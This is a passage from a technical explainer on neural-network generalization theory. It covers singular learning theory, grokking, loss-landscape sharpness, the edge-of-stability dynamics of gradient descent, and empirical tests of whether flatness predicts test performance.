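where C and ρ are positive constants and τ must exceed ρ. Fewer balls mean a smaller possible gap between training and test performance. The bound applies to weights already close to such a minimum, so it cannot determine which minimum training reaches.

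### Evidence from grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly improves on new data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training moves from a memorizing region with a high λ to a generalizing region with a lower one.

They trained two-layer networks with the activation z² to add numbers modulo a prime p. In their main experiment, p was 53 and the hidden layer had 1,024 neurons. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new sums increased sharply. Training accuracy barely changed during this time, and the estimate used only training data.

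The trace of the Hessian followed almost the same course as the estimated λ during the transition, so the transition alone does not show that λ contains more information than curvature. After accuracy levelled off, the estimated λ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, was removing unnecessary complexity while the remaining directions became steeper.

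They also derive formulas for λ, but these do not by themselves show that the generalizing solution has the lower value. For a typical generalizing solution with K hidden neurons, λ is K(3p − 1)/2, or 80,896 in the main experiment. For a memorizing solution, λ is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or at most 27,136. The figures are not directly comparable because the memorizing formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights. The formulas also cover generalizing solutions that effectively use fewer neurons, but such a solution would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024 to get below 27,136.

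In the experiments, the final estimate grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula for the generalizing solution predicts. This supports the predicted scaling but not the order of the two solutions. Cullen and colleagues say that their theory describes which region Bayesian inference favors, and that how it fully connects to SGD remains an open question.

### Criticism and replies

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. A low λ means that a function is easy to specify precisely within a particular model, but the function may not be simple in any ordinary sense. Skalse illustrates this with a 15-parameter model of polynomials, constructed so that the function that looks more complicated has the lower λ.

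Lau and colleagues accept the distinction and give a simpler example with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where λ is ½, and f₂ at w = 0, where λ is 1/16. If the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1, 56% of the possible weights reproduce the lookup table with a squared error below 10⁻⁴, while 0.13% reproduce the simple function within the same error. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that λ is more closely related to simplicity in real neural networks.

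One defender of the theory, in the discussion of Skalse's essay, thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, apart from gaps such as the difference between Bayesian inference and SGD. The defender agrees that the theory is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data, and sees its main value in the study of sudden changes during training. Skalse expects low λ to correlate with simplicity in neural networks but thinks that deriving this requires further assumptions about the model.

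Even in the Bayesian setting, the limit of infinite data may not be relevant. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that large networks may need an impractical number of examples, in the worst case exponential in the number of weights, before Watanabe's formula becomes accurate. A small change to the loss can also remove exact degeneracy. For example, adding 0.001y² to x² + y⁴ makes every Hessian eigenvalue at the minimum positive and raises λ from ¾ to 1. But the low-loss area still shrinks almost in proportion to ε^(3/4) until the tolerance ε is around 10⁻⁶. With b = N/ln N, the estimator would need roughly 17 million examples to reach that tolerance.

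Vaintrob's main example is approximating a matrix by a product of two smaller ones. If many of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger, the theory gives the correct behaviour for large N. In trained networks, the singular values often decline as a power of their rank, with no gap between large and negligible ones. Vaintrob argues that treating the small ones as zero in this case gives the wrong growth rate for F. Vaintrob still values the experiments that use the estimator, but interprets their results as measurements of how the loss responds to random perturbations at a particular scale, without assuming that they give the exponent at an exact singularity.

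## What curvature says about the function a network has learned

A common argument starts from the stability threshold and concludes that large learning rates produce better networks. It has three premises:

1. Training settles only where the sharpness is below 2/η.
2. This limits which functions the network can learn.
3. The functions it can still learn generalize better, meaning that they do better on new data, or behave better in some other way.

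The stability theorem for minima on a continuum supports premise 1 for full-batch gradient descent. Small batches, momentum and adaptive step sizes change the limit but not the form of the argument. However, premise 1 is about weights, while premises 2 and 3 are about functions.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual intuition for premise 3. If the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, a flat minimum of the training loss still has a low loss on new data. For example, a shift of 0.1 raises a quadratic loss at its minimum by 0.01 if the curvature is 2, but by 0.5 if the curvature is 100.

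### One function at any sharpness

Replacing a minimum (x, y) of the two-weight model by (αx, y/α) can make the sharpness arbitrarily large without changing the product xy, which determines the output.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) applies the same rescaling to ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling divides the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies those with respect to the second layer's by α². The paper proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, for every minimum with a nonzero Hessian there are arbitrarily sharp minima that compute the same function.

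Measuring flatness by the volume of the whole connected low-loss region doesn't help because this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero, as Dinh and colleagues show. In the two-weight model, the width of the low-loss strip around the hyperbola shrinks only in proportion to 1/x. The strip therefore has the same area between x = 10 and x = 100 as between x = 1 and x = 10, and each further tenfold increase in x adds that area again, so the total is infinite.

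A function that generalizes well can therefore have very sharp minima. But rescaling can lower the sharpness only so far. If the target in the two-weight model is c instead of 1, the sharpness at a minimum is x² + y², which is at least 2|c|. A minimum can be stable only if |c| is less than 1/η, so at η = 0.5 gradient descent cannot settle on a product larger than 2 in magnitude, however it is split between the two weights. In this model, low sharpness limits the function, as premise 2 requires, but high sharpness does not.

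Some replies to Dinh and colleagues defend the Hessian. Granziol points out in *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) that rescaling also changes the gradient, so the objection would count equally against training by gradients. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the ordinary Hessian governs how SGD moves, rather than a measure that is unaffected by rescaling. Both points are correct, but they support premise 1 and don't show that the sharpness of one copy is informative about how its function generalizes.

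The 2025 paper also measured curvature along low-loss paths between independently trained networks. The loss had no barrier along these paths, but the sharpness and the trace of the Hessian rose steeply and fell again only near the ends. If gradient noise pushes the weights toward lower curvature, as in the earlier valley example, it could keep a training run near its own end of the path. Curvature may then affect which of several connected solutions training keeps, even when they all fit the data equally well.

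### Measures that ignore rescaling

One way to remove the ambiguity is to multiply the Hessian by the weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses wᵀHw, where w holds the weights of one neuron and H is the corresponding part of the Hessian. If w grows by a factor of α, H shrinks by a factor of α², so wᵀHw stays the same. For the weight x in the two-weight model, this measure is x²y², which equals 1 at every minimum.

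Adaptive sharpness, which Andriushchenko and colleagues tested at scale, applies the same idea to perturbations of finite size. It measures how much the loss can rise if each weight changes by at most a fixed fraction of its own magnitude. In the two-weight model, changing both weights by 10% can raise the product from 1 to 1.21 and the loss to 0.022, at every point on the hyperbola. If each weight can instead change by up to 0.1 in absolute terms, the loss can rise to 0.022 at (1, 1) but to 0.52 at (10, 0.1).

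Transformers have symmetries that this measure does not cover. In an attention head, the matrices that produce queries and keys affect the output only through their product, so they have the matrix version of the rescaling symmetry described earlier. In a 64-dimensional head, the invertible matrix in that symmetry has 4,096 entries, while rescaling individual dimensions uses only the 64 on its diagonal. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) treats all weights related by such a symmetry as a single point and defines "geodesic sharpness" by how much the loss can rise within a certain distance of that point, with distance measured along shortest paths.

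In the two-weight model, removing the symmetry turns each hyperbola xy = c into the single number c, and the loss becomes ½(c − 1)². Each function then has a single curvature, but its value still depends on how we measure distance. At the minimum, the curvature is 1 if we measure distance by the change in c, and 2 if we measure it by the relative changes in x and y.

Other proposals discard different information. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows that a change of coordinates can set the trace of the Hessian to any positive value without changing the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, and therefore uses only those relative sizes. But rescaling a single neuron can change the relative sizes too. Two independent copies of the two-weight model, both at (1, 1), have nonzero eigenvalues 2 and 2. Moving one copy to (10, 0.1) changes them to 100 and 2. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision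 Boundary* (2023) relates the top eigenvectors to the boundary between a classifier's classes, and bases its measure on how simple that boundary is. Rescaling doesn't move the boundary, so it doesn't change the measure.

These measures fit premise 3 better than sharpness does, but they weaken the connection to premise 1, because the learning rate limits ordinary sharpness. In the two-weight model, whether and how fast the product xy converges depends on which of the weight settings that compute the same function the network is at.

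### From stability to smoothness

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) tries to keep both connections. For networks with one output and squared loss, it analyzes SGD on the space in which equivalent weights are a single point. It proves that if a zero-loss solution is stable in mean square there, the trace of the Hessian on that space is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size.

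The next step turns this bound into a statement about the function. Suppose the network first multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W, and let g be the derivative of the output with respect to Wz. The derivative of the output f with respect to W has length |g||z|, and its derivative with respect to the input is Wᵀg. Therefore

|∇_z f| ≤ ‖W‖ · |∇_W f| / |z|

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. At zero loss, the trace is the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. A small trace thus makes the output insensitive to small changes in the training inputs, provided that ‖W‖ is not large and no training input is close to zero.

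Miyagawa checked the first bound on a network with 10 neurons and 25 training examples. Of 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, 11 met the stability condition, and all 11 satisfied the bound. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether training produces such solutions. Ordinary SGD also differs from the algorithm in the theorem, because its steps depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights it is at.

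Smoothness at the training inputs leads to generalization only if new inputs lie close to them. Miyagawa assumes they do, but in high dimensions this requires an enormous amount of training data. For example, a grid with ten positions per dimension has 100 points in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten.

### Neurons that the training data rarely activate

Far from the training data, curvature can leave the function completely unconstrained. Suppose all training inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and add to a network the neuron

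a · max(0, z − 2)

The neuron outputs zero on every training input, whatever its weight a is, and still does if its other weights change slightly. Small changes to its weights therefore leave the training loss constant, so the neuron adds only zero eigenvalues to the Hessian. But at z = 3 the neuron adds a to the network's output, and a can be a million.

No refinement of the Hessian detects this neuron. Rescaling-invariant measures, finite perturbations within the inactive region, and the learning coefficient all depend on the training loss, which is the same for every a. The norm of the weights does depend on a. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives generalization bounds for learners that minimize training loss, sharpness and norm together. Its stated reason for including the norm is that rescaling often lowers either the norm or the sharpness while raising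 the other, but the norm also penalizes a large inactive neuron.

Gradient descent wouldn't increase a while the neuron is inactive on every training input, because the gradient for a is then zero. A large a would have to come from the initial weights or from earlier training, when some input still activated the neuron. Neurons that are active on very few training inputs are more likely to arise in practice, and the sharpness limit can constrain them almost as little.

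Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied this for two-layer networks in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*. Suppose a neuron with outgoing weight v responds to only one of N training examples, whose input vector has length 1. At zero loss, the curvature for changes to the neuron's incoming weights is then v²/N. If this curvature can't exceed a threshold of 20, v can be as large as about 4.5 with one training example and about 141 with 1,000.

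In high dimensions, it is easy to find a direction in which only a few examples lie beyond a given cutoff, so a network can contain many neurons that each activate on only a few examples. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering". They prove that the gap between training and test performance at stable minima still goes to zero as the number of examples n grows, even if the training loss is not zero. But for d-dimensional inputs, the worst-case gap shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data when d is 10, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when d is 100.

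Solutions with small weights avoid this exponential growth. In one experiment, gradient descent with a large learning rate produced neurons that had large weights and were rarely active, and the network's mean squared error was about 1.1. Adding a penalty on the squared weights reduced the error to about 0.055. All three premises have been proved for this class of networks, but the guarantee is too weak to explain good performance in high dimensions.

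### When the learning rate changes what a network learns

The bounds on stable functions leave open whether different learning rates produce different functions in practice. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) found a task where they do. Each input is a list of d = 200 random noise values, with 3 added to or subtracted from one entry at a random position. The network has to tell whether the 3 was added or subtracted. It has three trainable weights: a bias b, and two outgoing weights a⁺ and a⁻. Its output is a⁺ Σᵢ max(0, zᵢ + b) + a⁻ Σᵢ max(0, −zᵢ + b), where the zᵢ are the entries of the input. A negative b makes the neurons output zero for small entries, which are nearly all noise.

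Ahn and colleagues started every run at b = 0 and kept the learning rate η times the number of steps at 10, so that runs with larger learning rates would not train for longer. b hardly moved at η = 0.000025 and η = 0.00025, but at η = 0.0025 it fell clearly while the loss went up and down. Larger learning rates also gave higher test accuracy.

The stability threshold predicts where the change occurs. Early in training, the loss approximately depends on b and on A = d(a⁻ + a⁺) through A·g(b), where g(b) is the average of max(0, z + b) for standard normal z. The best A is 0, and the curvature there is g(b)²/4. Because of how A is defined, its effective learning rate is 2d²η. At b = 0, g² is 1/(2π), so the curvature times the effective learning rate reaches 2 at

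η = 8π/d² ≈ 0.0006

Above this value, A oscillates and the oscillation pushes b down, which reduces the curvature until A can settle. At η = 0.0025, b must fall to about −0.5. For this approximate model, Ahn and colleagues prove that b ends within order 1/d² of zero when η is below the threshold. When η is above it, b ends below zero by an amount that does not vanish as d grows. The ability to filter out noise thus follows from the limit on curvature.

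This network has only three weights, and its design already contains the right features. Ahn and colleagues also saw biases decrease while the loss oscillated in a larger two-layer network and in ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, but their theorem does not cover those networks.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, looked for a more general effect. The neural tangent kernel is the matrix K = JJᵀ, whose entries are inner products between the output gradients of pairs of training examples. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, K determines how fast each pattern of errors shrinks. Jiang and colleagues measured how well K matches the vector of targets y by the kernel–target alignment

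yᵀKy / (|y|²‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm. The alignment is 1 if K is proportional to yyᵀ.

They trained networks on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, starting from the same initial weights and stopping at roughly the same training loss. Networks trained with larger learning rates ended with higher alignment. At the edge of stability, alignment rose mostly while sharpness was falling, as these average changes per step in successive periods show.

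| Network | While sharpness fell | While sharpness rose |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer fully connected | 0.0029, 0.0048, 0.0065 | 0.0003, −0.0014 |
| Vision transformer | 0.00067, 0.00033, 0.00023 | −0.00004, −0.00005, −0.00004 |

But kernel alignment depends on the parameters as well as the function they compute. In the two-layer linear network that Jiang and colleagues analyze, the output on the training data is cv and the kernel is c²XᵀX + vvᵀ, where X contains the inputs, c is the size of the second layer and v comes from the first. Once the network fits the targets, dividing c by 10 and multiplying v by 10 aligns the kernel much more closely with them without changing any output. Higher alignment at equal loss therefore doesn't prove that the function is different. The test loss is more direct evidence, and Jiang and colleagues found that it improved after the period of oscillation.

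### Which examples benefit from the edge of stability

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, changed the learning rate partway through training to see which examples the change affected. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images of cars and trucks, using full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss at η = 0.01. When the sharpness first reached the stability threshold of 200, they split the run into two branches. One continued unchanged at the edge of stability. In the other, they halved the learning rate, which doubled the threshold and let the sharpness rise again. They compared the branches at equal values of η times the number of steps.

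They tracked four groups of 50 images:

- typical images close to the average of their class
- images near the boundary between the classes
- "input-outliers", which they made by pushing typical images far away from the other class
- "output-outliers", typical images with the wrong label

Across five random seeds, the loss on both kinds of outliers fell faster in the branch that stayed at the edge. The loss on typical and boundary images fell faster in the branch that left it.

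Self-stabilization explains why there has to be a trade-off. Its drift toward lower sharpness reduces a group's loss if following that group's own gradient would also lower the sharpness. For the training set as a whole, following the gradient would raise the sharpness, so the drift pushes the total loss up, and some groups can gain from it only if others lose.

To predict which groups gain, Kwag and colleagues measured how closely each group's gradient aligned with the top Hessian eigenvector. The squared cosine approached 1 for the input-outliers as training reached the edge of stability, but stayed below 0.2 for boundary images. When they moved the input-outliers the same distance in random directions rather than a shared direction, the alignment fell sharply and the advantage largely disappeared. To gain, a group also needs its gradient to stay large. With cross-entropy, the gradients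 of confidently classified images vanish, and the advantage passed to the wrongly labelled images.

This is good evidence that the learning rate affects what a network learns from its data, because the two branches are identical up to the split. But lower sharpness here went together with faster fitting of wrong labels, which is usually a disadvantage. The trade-off also appeared with convolutional and residual networks, other optimizers and another image dataset, though it weakened as the number of classes grew.

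### Does low sharpness predict generalization?

Earlier studies, mostly of convolutional networks on small image datasets, had found that flatter networks tend to generalize better. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models, many of them transformers. They measured flatness with adaptive sharpness, mainly a worst-case version in which each weight could change by up to 0.2% of its size, or 0.05% for BERT. They reported the Kendall rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is the share of model pairs that the two rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If flatter models generalize better, this correlation should be clearly positive.

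| Models | Number | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP, an image–text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | No useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on three altered versions of it |
| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 50 | Weak, at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
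| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Not strongly positive, and −0.68 for one version |

They also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the flattest models generalize well even if some sharp ones do too. None of the comparisons consistently supported it.

Training settings such as the learning rate are confounders that explain part of this. Adaptive sharpness varied mainly with these settings, and their effect on test error depends on the task. A large learning rate often helps when a network trains from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can damage features the model learned from a much larger dataset. The CLIP models fine-tuned with larger learning rates tended to be flatter but did worse on the altered images. For the ResNets, the correlation was strong among models trained with the same data augmentation, but not across all the models.

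The curvature at the minimum may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 10, the curvature at the minimum is 101, but at a distance of 0.5 the loss is only 0.625. A quadratic loss with curvature 10 is about ten times flatter at the minimum, but it reaches 1.25 at the same distance. Which loss is flatter therefore depends on the size of the perturbation.

Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness with a small radius depends mostly on the gradient rather than the Hessian. This affects the ImageNet models, which were not trained to zero loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore restricted the CIFAR-10 comparison to networks with at most 1% training error and tried 12 definitions of sharpness and several radii, but the overall conclusion didn't change.

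The diagonal linear network, a model simple enough to solve, suggests that no single definition of sharpness can work for all data. Each of its coefficients βᵢ is a product uᵢvᵢ of two weights, as in the two-weight model. With suitable scaling, the average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ| and the worst-case version is the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) have sum 2 and maximum 2, while (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) have sum 3.6 and maximum 0.9, so the first solution is flatter by the average-case measure but sharper by the worst-case one. The average-case measure is the better guide to generalization if the true coefficients are sparse, and the worst-case measure is better if they are evenly spread. Even for a sparse target, the average-case measure's correlation with generalization was only about 0.8.

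Later work found stronger correlations but did not make them easier to use. da Silva and colleagues suspected that earlier measures had failed on transformers because they ignored the symmetries of attention. Their geodesic sharpness, in two versions with different measures of distance, gave these rank correlations with generalization:

| Setting | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, two versions |
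|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| Vision transformers on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| BERT on sentence pairs | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

The correlations are all stronger than with adaptive sharpness, but their sign differs between tasks, so one needs test results from the same task to know whether a flatter model is better or worse. Da Silva and colleagues say this limits the measure's value for prediction until someone explains the variation. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) again found that flatter fine-tuned CLIP models did worse on altered data. Measuring each layer separately was more informative for models whose weights lie between those of the original and the fine-tuned model.

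Some methods that lower sharpness do improve test accuracy. One is sharpness-aware minimization, which trains the network to have low loss at nearby weights as well. Another is variational learning, which averages gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the weights. In *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) found that variational learning reached lower sharpness and higher test accuracy on CIFAR-10 than ordinary full-batch gradient descent with a fully connected network, a residual network and a vision transformer.

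They explain the lower sharpness by a stricter threshold. For one weight at distance s from the minimum of a quadratic with curvature h, averaging over n copies with variance σ² lowers the loss on average only if

h < (2/η) · s² / (s² + σ²/n)

More noise or fewer copies lower this limit. On an exact quadratic, random jitter outweighs further progress above the limit, but the weight stays bounded as long as h is below 2/η. In the neural networks, however, the sharpness hovered near the corresponding limit.

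These experiments show that the method helps, but they don't establish that sharpness is the reason. The earlier analysis of drift showed that computing gradients at perturbed weights also changes the objective. This computation may lead training to different functions for reasons that sharpness does not measure.

### Behaviour on other inputs

The BERT models directly test whether curvature predicts behaviour. They were all trained on the same sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. They differed only in the random seed and had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test examples. They were also tested on HANS, a dataset of pairs on which shortcuts such as counting shared words give the wrong answer. On one part of HANS, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Adaptive sharpness hardly correlated with these differences, so it did not identify the models that relied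 on shortcuts.

Two solutions can have the same training loss and the same Hessian but compute different functions, as a model with two weights shows. Let the output be w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, and suppose z₂ is zero in every training example. The training loss then depends only on w₁, so solutions with the same w₁ but with w₂ = 5 and w₂ = −5 have the same loss and Hessian. On the input (0, 1), however, the output is w₂, so one solution outputs 5 and the other −5. Adding noise to w₂ doesn't affect the training loss but changes the output on this input by the full size of the noise.

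To find out whether a behaviour survives a change to the weights, one has to perturb the weights by a definite amount and measure the behaviour itself. This also applies to a fine-tuned language model, whose training examples may cover only a few of the situations in which it will act. Suppose two fine-tuned models fit the same examples, but the fine-tuning loss rises more slowly for one of them when random noise is added to the weights. That model's fit to the examples is more robust, but the comparison does not show how either model behaves on other prompts, or whether that behaviour would survive the noise.

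Kwag and colleagues measured behaviour directly in preliminary tests on images of cats and dogs. They compared the branch that stayed at the edge of stability with the one that left it, using adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause errors. With the usual input-outliers, the boundary images aligned most closely with the top eigenvector, and the branch at the edge was more robust on test images near the boundary. When they moved the input-outliers more than three times as far, the outliers aligned most closely with the top eigenvector instead, and the other branch became more robust.

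The results on inputs far from the training data also depended on the outliers. The branch at the edge did better on very distant images only when the training outliers were farther away. Changing 50 of the 10,000 training images reversed which branch did better, although each of these tests used a single random seed.
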